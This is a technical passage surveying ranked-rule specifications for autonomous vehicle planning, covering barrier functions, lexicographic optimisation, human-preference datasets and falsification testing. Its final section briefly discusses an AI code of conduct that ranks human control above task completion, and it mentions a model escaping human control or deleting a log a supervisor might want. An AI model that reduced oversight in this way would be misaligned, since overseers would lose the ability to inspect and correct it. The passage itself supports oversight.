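By contrast, the planner developed by Xiao and colleagues starts with every rule and drops the least important ones only when it cannot satisfy them all. The method first appeared in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, which is also the source of the earlier example in which the planner dropped the minimum-speed rule.

The rules form a structure called TORQ, short for "total order over equivalence classes". Rules of equal priority share a class, and the classes are strictly ranked, so any two rules can be compared. Trajectories are compared lexicographically, starting with the highest-ranked class. A trajectory's score for a class is its highest score on any rule in that class, and lower scores are better. In one example, clearance from parked vehicles ranks first, lane keeping and the speed limit share second place, and comfort comes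 last. A trajectory that breaks the clearance rule loses to two that do not. Of those two, the one that scores 0.1 in the second class beats the one that scores 0.4.

In a rulebook, two trajectories can be incomparable if each does better on one of two equally ranked rules. TORQ always produces a winner, but only because every score lies between 0 and 1, and the author's scaling determines how much speeding counts as equal to a given departure from the lane.

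To keep a rule satisfied, the planner uses a control barrier function, a margin $b(x)$ that is non-negative as long as the car complies. In its simplest form, the car must choose its controls so that

$$\dot b(x) \geq -\alpha(b(x)),$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Suppose a car must stay 2 metres from a pedestrian and $\alpha(b) = b$ per second. At 8 metres the margin is 6, so the car may approach at up to 6 m/s. At 3 metres it may approach at only 1 m/s.

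The planner directly controls only jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and steering acceleration, which take time to affect a distance. For distances, Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the condition three times. They apply it first to the margin, then to the amount by which the car meets the first condition, and then to the amount by which it meets the second. At any moment, the final condition is linear in the controls, so the planner can choose jerk and steering acceleration by solving a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

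The function $b$ also has to be smooth, and the distance between two rectangular vehicles is not, because the closest points can jump from a corner to an edge. Xiao and colleagues cover each vehicle with equal discs along its centre line and keep the discs apart. For a vehicle of length $l$ and width $w$ with $z$ discs, the smallest sufficient radius is

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{w}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{l}{2z}\right)^2}.$$

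Three discs covering a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide each need a radius of 1.17 metres. They stick out 27 centimetres on each side, so the planner might reject a narrow gap that the car could fit through. Using more discs reduces this overhang but adds constraints, since every disc on the car needs a constraint for every disc on every other vehicle.

If no solution satisfies all the rules, the planner relaxes one class or a combination of classes and starts again from the beginning of the drive. With the three classes above, it relaxes comfort first, then the middle class alone, then both, and only then clearance. If 1 stands for a relaxed class and 0 for an enforced one, with clearance as the first digit, the attempts count up in binary from 000 to 111. Three classes need at most 8 attempts, but ten could need 1,024, whereas preemptive optimisation would solve ten problems. Each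 attempt also requires solving a quadratic program at every time step, and the planner may have to repeat the whole drive to tune how it tracks the intended path.

Relaxing a rule does not switch it off. The planner adds a slack variable $\delta_i$ to the condition for each relaxed rule and minimises

$$\int_0^T \Big( J(\lVert u \rVert) + p_e\delta_e^2 + \sum_i p_i\delta_i^2 \Big)\,dt,$$

where $J$ measures control effort, $\delta_e$ is the slack for following the intended path, and more important rules get larger weights $p_i$. This is a weighted sum, so the ranking strictly protects only the classes still in force. If the planner has relaxed both lane keeping and comfort, it can accept a larger lane departure in exchange for a smoother ride. The slack also measures how far the car breaks the barrier condition, not the violation score itself, so minimising one does not always minimise the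 other.

The offline version assumes that everyone's movements are known in advance, so it suits the analysis of recorded drives. For use on the road, Xiao and colleagues plan over a short horizon and include only the rules that concern road users within sensor range. They also use the offline version as a test, in which a recorded trajectory fails if the planner finds a better one. A pass therefore shows only that this planner found nothing better. They acknowledge that even a slightly better alternative fails a drive, and suggest a "provisional pass" for such cases.

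### Keeping every rule in the sum

Lexicographic Descent, the method of Penlington and colleagues, avoids committing to one level at a time. It minimises

$$F(x,k) = r_0(x) + w_1(k)\,r_1(x) + \cdots + w_{N-1}(k)\,r_{N-1}(x),$$

where $r_0$ is the most important rule and $k$ counts the steps taken so far. After each step, all the weights $w_i(k)$ shrink towards zero, and each shrinks faster than the one before it in the sum. Early in the search, all the rules influence where the trajectory goes. Later, the top rule dominates.

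Penlington and colleagues prove that the result converges to the set of trajectories where no small change can improve the top rule to first order. The preemptive method has the same guarantee, which is much weaker than a guarantee that the planner finds the lexicographic optimum. How often the planner finds that optimum depends on how fast the weights shrink.

They demonstrate this on a problem with two coordinates, each between −2 and 2, and two rules:

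$$r_0 = (x_2^2 - 1)^2, \qquad r_1 = (x_1 - 1)^2 + (x_2 - 2)^2.$$

The top rule is zero along two lines, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, with a ridge between them. The second rule is the squared distance from the point (1, 2), so the optimum is (1, 1), the nearest point to it on either line. They ran three schedules from 10,000 random starting points, with a million steps each:

| Weight of the second rule at step $k$ | First step with a weight below 0.3013 | Starts that reached the optimum |
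|---|---|---|
| $1/1.1^k$ | 13 | 2.5% |
| $1/(1 + 0.1k)$ | 24 | 73.5% |
| $1/(k+1)^{1/4}$ | 121 | 100% |

While the weight is above 0.3013, the sum has only one low point, near the upper line, and the search moves toward it from any start. Below 0.3013, a second low point appears near the lower line. The slowest schedule gives the search enough time to cross the ridge between the two low points. Under the middle schedule, searches that began below about $x_2 = -0.9$ did not cross in time and ended at (1, −1).

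With the fastest schedule, the search can also stop too early. Once it reaches either line, only the second rule can move it along the line towards $x_1 = 1$, and the sum of the remaining weights limits how far it can go. The weights in this schedule add up to 10, and 96% of the searches stopped before they reached $x_1 = 1$. Penlington and colleagues therefore recommend weights whose sum grows without limit, as in the other two schedules, though they prove only that a large enough sum is necessary.

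The perfect score also depends on the example, because the second rule pulls the search towards the correct line. If the top rule were slightly violated along the upper line and fully satisfied along the lower one, the second rule could keep the search on the wrong line permanently. Penlington and colleagues warn that the low point the search follows at first may lead to a poor solution.

### Lexicographic Descent on the road

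Penlington and colleagues then compared the method with preemptive optimisation in traffic simulated from Waymo's public driving dataset. The car replanned every 0.1 seconds over a four-second horizon, while other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The car had five ranked rules: avoid collisions and keep clear of others, stay on the correct carriageway, keep to the speed limit, arrive on time, and stay in lane. Both methods used 480 solver steps per plan, so the comparison concerns plan quality rather than running time.

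The two methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, meaning they differed by no more than 0.001 on any rule. Lexicographic Descent had the lower average violation on all five rules. A few scenarios account for the preemptive method's high averages. In two of them, the method got stuck on a poor solution, its car left the road and stopped, and the lower levels could not undo the mistake.

The cut-in test was designed to expose this weakness. A traffic jam fills the car's lane and the lane to its right, and a vehicle from the free left lane cuts in ahead and brakes. A stationary vehicle occupies the destination, so the car cannot satisfy the arrival rule. It can stop behind the traffic or move into the left lane, which breaks the lane rule but gets it closer to its destination. Arrival ranks above lane keeping, so the car should change lanes.

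Over 15 variants with different starting positions and speeds, Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 and produced the better trajectory in 13. The preemptive method stayed behind the traffic every time. Yet Lexicographic Descent had the higher average violation on the three most important rules:

| Rule, highest first | Lexicographic Descent | Preemptive |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and clearance | 0.0038 | 0.000056 |
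| Correct carriageway | 0.051 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0.00035 | 0 |
| Arrival | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Lane keeping | 0.25 | 0.026 |

The count of 13 treats each variant separately and ignores differences of up to 0.001 on a rule. A single bad case can make an average high. In one of the two exceptions, the car exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 m/s for 0.2 seconds. In the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed the car onto the shoulder.

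If the tolerance applies to the same scores, the two exceptions account for at least three-quarters of the difference on the top rule. The averages differ by about 0.0037, which is 0.056 over 15 variants. Lexicographic Descent can have been at most 0.001 worse in each of the 13 variants it won, or 0.013 in total. The most likely source of the rest is the car on the shoulder, because the top rule also penalises insufficient clearance.

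Penlington and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to solver tuning, but the choice of weights may also have contributed. In the driving tests, the weight of rule $i$ after $k$ steps is $(k+1)^{-i/8}$. After 480 steps, the carriageway rule still has a weight of 0.46 and the speed limit 0.21. The final plan therefore comes from a weighted sum in which lower rules still have substantial weight, so the planner can accept a small violation of the top rule to avoid a larger violation of a lower one.

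An engineer who ranks collisions first and judges each method by its expected violation would choose the preemptive method here, even though it lost 13 of 15 comparisons. The test is good evidence that the preemptive method gets stuck, but much weaker evidence that Lexicographic Descent is safer. In this test, both methods also started every plan from zero. Planners normally start from the previous plan, as both methods did in the 150 ordinary scenarios.

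### Twelve requirements in one number

The April 2026 planner by Halder and colleagues handles ranked STL requirements, even when their scores cannot be used in graph search and are too irregular for gradient descent. It sorts violations into numbered intervals and encodes the interval numbers in a single score. *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints*, an earlier paper by Halder, Christ and Althoff, used optimisation with continuous and integer variables. In such formulations, STL requirements add many binary variables, and computing time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

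The 2026 planner searches by sampling instead. Its solver is a version of model predictive path integral control (MPPI) and works as follows:

1. Start with a sequence of accelerations and steering movements, and create 1,000 random variations of it.
2. Simulate the trajectory for each variation and calculate its score.
3. Average the variations, with far more weight on those with low scores, to get a new starting sequence.
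4. Repeat this for 20 rounds with smaller and smaller variations, and reduce their number to 100 by the last round.
5. Return the best trajectory from any round.

Each plan covers three seconds and involves about 11,000 simulated trajectories. The requirements can take any form because the solver only needs to calculate scores.

Halder and colleagues tested this approach with twelve ranked requirements. Respecting the vehicle's physical limits ranks first and avoiding collisions second, followed by making way for ambulances, keeping various distances, staying in lane and giving way at intersections. Speed limits, traffic flow, comfort and punctuality come last. The first two requirements are pass-or-fail, and the other ten have 31 violation intervals each. The combined score fits into 52 bits, one for each of the first two requirements and five for each of the others.

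As described earlier, when no trajectory avoids a collision, nothing in the pass-or-fail collision score makes the car brake. The planner then chooses a trajectory using lower-ranked requirements, such as staying in lane and maintaining traffic flow. Halder and colleagues note that other intervals are possible. Sorting collisions into intervals by impact speed would fix this weakness, but would require a few more digits.

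They compared the planner with preemptive optimisation on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Their planner averaged 0.38 seconds per plan. The preemptive version, which ran the same solver once for each requirement, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. In the remaining scenarios, the two produced trajectories of nearly identical quality.

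The difference in time is about what one would expect from solving twelve problems instead of one. The failures are weaker evidence against the preemptive method itself, because the trajectory from one level always satisfies the constraints of the next, so a solution existed in every scenario. The solver failed to find it because it discarded every sample that did not exactly match the earlier results. A version that kept the previous trajectory as a fallback would always have returned a solution.

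Sampling does not guarantee the best trajectory either. On 10,000 small problems with a known optimum, the planner's score averaged 0.26% above the lowest possible, compared with 4.13% for the solver it was based on. Higher-ranked requirements occupy the leading digits of the score, so a small percentage error usually affects only the lower-ranked ones. On the CommonRoad scenarios, Halder and colleagues compared their solver with five others, each allowed about the same number of samples. It did at least as well as simple random sampling in 93.1% of scenarios, but an existing planner called Frenetix found a better trajectory in about a quarter of them.

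In a longer simulation, the car turned left at a busy intersection while another driver waited to enter. The planner assumed that all other vehicles would keep their current velocity, so it predicted that the waiting driver would stay put, and the car began to cross. The driver then cut in, and the car had to brake hard. The ranking worked as intended, but changing it would not have corrected the planner's poor prediction.

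The planner is also still too slow for its own test setting. The simulated car needed a new plan every 0.2 seconds, but each plan took nearly twice as long to compute on a powerful workstation. Veer and colleagues report 7 to 10 plans a second for their planner, which maximises the reward described earlier, based on pass-or-fail verdicts. The two figures come from different rules, scenarios and computers, so they allow only a rough comparison. Halder and colleagues have yet to test their planner on a real vehicle.

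### When a drone has more than one best route

All these planners need every rule to have a definite place in the ranking. nuTonomy's developers did this by adding priorities to their rulebook until every pair of rules was ranked, then used minimum-violation planning on a graph. A planner can instead keep the partial ranking and return every trajectory that no other trajectory beats.

In February 2026, Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli published *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks* in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*. Iowa State University's article about the paper describes the framework as a common language for logical rules, constraints and goals such as minimising travel time. In the article, Wongpiromsarn says the method identifies all the optimal actions under a set of priorities, so investigators can check whether a robot's choice was among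 them. She also says the algorithms efficiently produced plans for complex priority structures and outperformed standard methods in situations where those methods fail, but the article gives no running times or success rates to support this.

The article's example is a drone that can fly through a narrow gap between two buildings or take the long way around. Suppose it should stay 3 metres from every wall and arrive on time, and nobody has ranked these two rules. It has three routes, none of which involves a collision:

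| Route | Missing clearance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Through the gap | 1 m | 0 s |
| Around the nearer building | 0 m | 90 s |
| Around both buildings | 0 m | 120 s |

The first two routes are optimal, and the third loses to the second.

Finding all the optimal routes can take much more work than finding one. A graph search can keep a single best route to each point under a strict ranking, but under a partial ranking it has to keep every route that no other beats, because any of them might be part of an optimal trip. If the drone passes ten such gaps in a row, each with a different width and detour, up to 1,024 routes can remain. Merging routes with nearly identical scores would shorten the list but could remove a route slightly better than the one kept.

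If the planner picks one of the remaining routes at random, the drone may take the gap on Monday and the detour on Tuesday in identical conditions. Both flights comply with the rulebook, but an operator who wants predictable behaviour has to add a tie-breaking rule or rank clearance against delay.

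## Checking a specification against human judgement and in testing

A planner can follow a specification exactly and still drive in a way that most people find wrong. The cause may be the ranking, a clearance threshold that is too wide, a violation score that gives speed too little weight, or a missing rule. A proof that the planner meets its specification cannot reveal such mistakes, because it does not test the specification itself. Engineers look for them by comparing the specification's results with people's judgements and by searching in simulation for situations in which the car fails.

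### The Reasonable Crowd dataset

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected opinions on 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Annotators watched two videos of a car crossing the same scenario in different ways and picked the more reasonable one. Sixty-five people, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, made 40,560 such choices about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. Each annotator had to have driven at least 20,000 miles in North America, have a good record on the platform and pass a test made up of easy pairs.

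The researchers turned these votes into one answer per pair with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each drive $x$ a score $s_x$ and assumes that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}.$$

Software finds the scores that best fit the votes, and the drive with the higher score counts as the right answer. Since each drive has only one score, the answers cannot form a cycle, even if the majority votes do. The median annotator agreed with these answers 84.1% of the time. A specification could in principle agree more often, even every time, because pooling many votes cancels some of the individual errors.

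Experts had written a 14-rule rulebook without seeing the data. It left 118 pairs incomparable, mostly because the experts had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. On the remaining 1,564 pairs, it matched people's answers 78.9% of the time. The researchers then trained a small decision tree on the data to handle the incomparable pairs, and the combination scored 78.4% across all pairs. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached 82.3% using the same 14 violation scores. The trained models were tested only on scenarios they had not been trained on.

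The results vary with how far the annotators agreed among themselves:

| Annotators who chose the more popular drive | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

Errors in the first row hardly matter, since people were almost evenly split. But the rulebook also got about 100 pairs wrong in the last row, where nearly everyone agreed. These make up roughly a quarter of its errors and are the most useful to examine.

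### Learning from disagreements

Helou and colleagues traced several disagreements between the annotators and the rulebook to particular faults in the rulebook. In one scenario, all 14 annotators wanted the car to stay in its lane as it passed a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The rulebook favoured a lane change because staying in the lane broke its clearance rule, so the required clearance was probably too large. In another, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the drive with the larger clearance violation, because the car in the other drive was going much faster. The required clearance should therefore rise more steeply with speed. A third scenario showed that the rulebook had no rule about giving way to people at a crosswalk.

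A fourth disagreement concerned strict ranking. One drive went slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and the other passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. Staying on the correct side ranked above keeping clearance, yet all 14 annotators chose the drive that crossed over. Swapping the two rules would make the ranking agree with the annotators on this pair, but the car would then drive deep into the oncoming lane to gain a few centimetres of clearance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of the higher rule below a threshold learned from data, which amounts to the clipping described earlier.

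The percentages also count every error equally, however serious it is. In one pair, the car hit either a vehicle or a pedestrian, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred that it hit the vehicle. The rulebook ranked the two outcomes the same way, but the random forest and a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the scores, both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. That mistake lowers the random forest's agreement with annotators by only 0.06 percentage points. A model can therefore match human judgements more often than a rulebook does and still be a worse specification.

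### Grouping nineteen rules

Chang and colleagues calculate that there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to order the 19 rules of their ScenicRules benchmark if some pairs may stay unranked. Even strict rankings number about $10^{17}$. Their remedy is to sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups:

- **Safety-critical** rules directly affect the safety of road users.
- **Road compliance** rules keep the car where the road layout allows it to be.
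- **Safety-enhancing** rules make traffic safer and smoother, though breaking one may not cause immediate danger.
- **Precautionary** rules reduce risks that may arise later.
- **Social interpretability** rules make the car predictable to others.
- **Progress** means getting closer to the destination.
- **Comfort** rules limit jolts and hard acceleration.

If one group outranks another, every rule in the first outranks every rule in the second. Seven groups have only 5,040 strict rankings, and an author can adapt the specification by moving whole groups. For a car with weak brakes, for example, the author could move the precautionary and safety-enhancing rules up. But an author who wants to move just one rule has to split its group.

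Chang and colleagues tested a ranking of the first five groups on the Reasonable Crowd pairs. It put safety-critical rules first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing, social interpretability and precautionary rules. The table shows agreement with people's answers, with the reported spread:

| Method | Agreement | Fitted to the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rulebook with decision tree | 78.4 ± 2.8% | Only the tree |
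| Logistic regression | 79.1 ± 2.5% | Yes |
| Ranked groups | 80.9 ± 1.8% | No |
| Ranked groups with tuned thresholds | 81.8 ± 2.0% | Only the thresholds |
| Random forest | 82.3 ± 2.4% | Yes |

The differences are small compared with the spreads, so the order of the methods is uncertain. Still, a ranking that people can read and check did about as well as models trained on the data. Chang and colleagues say they designed the ranking independently of the dataset, but they took some of their rules from the 2021 paper, which had already reported lessons from the same data.

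They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. The breakdown for the earlier rulebook suggests this is only part of the explanation, since many of its errors were on pairs where people agreed. The test also left out progress and comfort because of dataset limitations, so it provides no evidence that people accept the low rank of those two groups.

### A separate ranking for each scenario

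Chang and colleagues then used software to choose a ranking for each of the 92 scenarios. It kept the safety-critical group on top, tried swapping each pair of the other four groups, made the swap that most improved agreement with people, and repeated this until no swap helped. Agreement rose to 85.97%, the same as the best result from trying every possible order. When the software could swap only neighbouring groups, agreement reached 85.08%.

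These figures are scored on the same answers the algorithm used to choose each ranking. Chang and colleagues report no held-out test set for this experiment, although they used one when tuning the thresholds. The gain over the single ranking is 5 percentage points, or about 84 pairs across 92 scenarios, which is less than one extra pair per scenario.

Chance alone could produce a gain of that size. If two rankings disagree on four pairs in a scenario and neither is better, each answer is like a coin toss. A ranking chosen in advance will match two of the four answers on average. Choosing whichever ranking did better after seeing the answers gives an average of 2.75, a gain of 0.75 pairs. The experiment therefore fits the idea that people's priorities depend on the situation, but is weak evidence for it. A better test would tune the ranking on some of a scenario's drives and score it on others.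 A real car would also need a way to decide which ranking applies in a new situation.

In one of the tuned scenarios, several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the default ranking favoured a lane change to give them more room. Most annotators preferred that the car hold its course. The software matched this preference by ranking social interpretability above the safety-enhancing rules, but Chang and colleagues suspect that the annotators' real reason was responsibility, because the pedestrians had caused the clearance violation themselves.

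A new ranking or a rule that exempts violations caused by others would fit these answers, and a smaller required clearance might too. The three would lead to different behaviour in other scenarios. Under the new ranking, for example, the car might also hold its course when it was the one getting too close. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to ask people about scenarios where each explanation implies a different answer or, as Helou and colleagues recommend for future datasets, ask annotators for their reasons.

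### Changing a rule's formula

Chang and colleagues also kept the ranking fixed and changed how individual rules measured violations. One change, scoring clearance by its sum over time instead of its worst moment, made almost no difference, as described earlier. The other two had larger effects:

| Change | Agreement | Pairs with a different preferred drive | Pairs with a different deciding rule |
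|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Define "front", "left" and "right" by the car's heading | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Check only the car's centre for "correct side of the road" | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The original rules use the car's future path to decide whether another vehicle is in front or to one side. On a bend, a vehicle directly ahead of the car may not be on that path. Using the car's heading instead changed the deciding rule in 15% of all pairs, but changed which drive was preferred in only 1.4%. The choice therefore has little effect on agreement figures, but where the deciding rule changes, an investigator would get a different explanation of why the car acted as it did.

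If the rule checks only the car's centre, almost half the car can be on the wrong side without breaking it. This one detail in one formula lowered agreement by 2 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between the 2021 rulebook and the new one.

### Searching for failures with a ranked specification

Comparisons with human judgement cover only the situations researchers show people, whereas falsification searches for new ones. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses scenarios written in Scenic, a programming language in which an engineer can give a quantity, such as another car's speed, as a range. The software picks a value from each range, simulates the drive, scores it and uses the score to choose the next values.

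To make that choice, it divides each range into buckets and takes the bucket with the highest value of

$$\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T}},$$

where $\mu$ is the share of tests in the bucket that ended in a violation, $T$ is the number of tests in the bucket and $t$ is the total number so far. The second term favours buckets that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 tests, one bucket has had 40 tests with violations in half of them, and another has had 5 tests with violations in a fifth. Their values are 0.98 and 1.56, so the search tries the second bucket next.

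When there are several rules, the software also keeps the worst drives found so far, as judged by a rulebook. Viswanadha and colleagues tested this on a car approaching an intersection along with five other vehicles. Each of the five rules required the car to stay at least 5 metres from one of the vehicles, measured between centres. With a ranking, the search found drives that broke four rules at once, or all five when it ran five simulations in parallel. Without a ranking, it found drives that broke three rules at once, or four with parallel simulations.

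The vehicles were equally important, so the ranking here only gave the search an order in which to build up failures. When the researchers merged the rules into one objective that counted only drives breaking all five, the search found nothing. That objective scored a drive that broke four rules the same as one that broke none, but the researchers also used a different search method in that test, which may have contributed to the failure.

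### The error value

*Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness in this search. When the search finds a worse drive, it discards the information it gathered from earlier ones. Suppose five rules are strictly ranked, and the search has found a drive that breaks the lower four. If it then finds one that breaks only the top rule, it loses its record of which buckets led to the other four violations.

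Their alternative gives each drive an error value, which is the sum of the weights of the rules it violates, and adds this value to a running total for the buckets that produced the drive. A rule that outranks $m$ others has weight $2^m$. In their example, $r_4$ ranks first, $r_3$ and $r_2$ share second place, and $r_1$ is last, so their weights are 8, 2, 2 and 1. A drive that breaks $r_4$, $r_2$ and $r_1$ therefore has an error value of $8 + 2 + 1 = 11$. As in the scoring by Veer and colleagues, powers of two ensure that breaking a rule counts for more than breaking all the rules below it.

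The error value ignores how badly a drive breaks each rule. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above lane keeping, so the weights are 2 and 1:

| Drive | Impact speed | Distance out of lane | Error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 m/s | 0 m | 2 |
| B | 1 m/s | 0.1 m | 3 |

The rulebook ranks A as worse, because its collision is more severe and collisions have the highest priority, but the error value ranks B as worse. This contradicts a proposition in the 2024 paper that a drive which violates the rulebook more severely always has the higher error value. The proposition holds if every rule is pass or fail. With graded rules, the error value does not guide a search towards harder collisions once it has found a gentle one, and may guide it towards adding trivial violations instead.

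The weights also create priorities that the author did not choose. Suppose the author has not ranked clearance against lane keeping, but has placed three comfort rules below clearance and none below lane keeping. Clearance then has a weight of 8 and lane keeping a weight of 1. Adding a fourth comfort rule below clearance would raise the weight of clearance to 16, even though the author's view of the two rules had not changed. The error value is therefore better suited to guiding a search than to judging which of two failures is worse.

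The same paper allows the ranking to change during a drive. When a car is far from an obstruction in its lane, keeping to its own side of the centre line ranks first, so that it does not cross too early. Once the car gets close, avoiding the obstruction ranks first, and after it has passed, the avoidance rule no longer applies. The software splits each drive into segments and checks each segment against its own ranking.

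### Tests on common and near-accident scenarios

For ScenicRules, Chang and colleagues used the error value to test two simulated drivers, a conventional planner that followed a given path and a neural network trained by trial and error. The 200 common scenarios each had two other vehicles, and half also had a pedestrian. The researchers chose them from 4,848 combinations of manoeuvres and positions, so that every combination left out differed from a chosen one in at most two features. They based 27 near-accident scenarios on collision reports filed in California. A language model converted the reports into Scenic programs, and people made small corrections.

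Each driver faced 30 variations of every scenario. The table shows the share of drives that broke at least one rule, and the average error value on a scale where 1 means that the drive broke every rule:

| Scenarios | Planner: any violation | Planner: error value | Network: any violation | Network: error value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
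| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The high violation rates do not estimate how often either driver would fail in normal traffic, because a drive counts as a failure if it breaks any rule, however slightly, and the search deliberately looks for failures. The error values are more informative. The planner's average error almost quadrupled from common to near-accident scenarios with vehicles only, so these scenarios led it to break more important rules. But the network's average was lower in near-accident scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists than in common ones with a pedestrian, so a situation that led one car to crash is not necessarily hard for another.

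The search also found different failures within one scenario. As the car went straight through an intersection, an oncoming vehicle turned left across its path. In one variation, the car failed to give way and hit the vehicle. In another, the car swerved and missed it but left the road. A ranked specification can record that the second failure is less serious.

### Who should set the ranking

Asking ordinary people to judge driving has an advantage, since there is no agreed definition of good driving and driverless cars have to share the road with everyone. But the annotators in the Reasonable Crowd study were all experienced North American drivers, so the study left out pedestrians who don't drive and people used to the traffic of Mumbai or Naples. If most drivers in a city fail to stop at crosswalks, a ranking learned from their preferences may place drivers' convenience above pedestrians'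 safety.

The videos also showed annotators only what happened, so a car that passes a child with 30 centimetres to spare looks fine if the child stands still. People who see only that outcome cannot say how much risk they would accept beforehand, so their answers cannot be used to set the risk thresholds discussed earlier. The other road users also never reacted to the car, and Helou and colleagues acknowledge that speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation.

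Majority preference is therefore better evidence about some parts of a specification than others. It can show that a threshold is too strict or that a rule is missing, because both depend on what people find reasonable in ordinary traffic. It is a poor basis for weighing a pedestrian's protection against a driver's convenience, since the majority may gain from a rule that harms a minority. Chang and colleagues in effect made this distinction when they fixed the safety-critical group at the top and used the data to reorder only the groups below it. Censi and colleagues propose that regulators set the safety priorities after public debate, which would give that fixed part a more legitimate source than a research team.

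Whoever sets the ranking will also have to revise it. At the June 2026 workshop of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, Henk Goossens of the Dutch research organisation TNO described a "flywheel" in which developers use a rulebook to evaluate driving automatically and then refine the rulebook. This process could correct faults like those in the Reasonable Crowd study. But a manufacturer that controls both the car and the rulebook could also improve its results by loosening the rules. An outside body would need to approve changes, or at least keep the old version and rerun the tests against it.

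### Ranked priorities written in prose

Developers of AI models also rank requirements, but usually in prose. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft from September 2026. THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it aims to keep humans in control and will guide the company's model development from 2027. Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman calls it a constitution of sorts in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

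Like the highest-ranked rules in a rulebook, this settles the clearest conflicts. A model should fail at a task rather than escape human control to complete it. Prose can also cover situations nobody foresaw, for which a formula would have no variable. But it does not measure violations. If a model deletes an old log file that a supervisor might have wanted to read, someone has to judge whether that reduces human control, and by how much. Read as a strict ranking, the code would forbid even the slightest reduction in control, whatever the benefit to the task. A sensible reader would allow for trivial cases without being told to, but the author of a rulebook has to write that allowance down as a threshold, which others can inspect and dispute.
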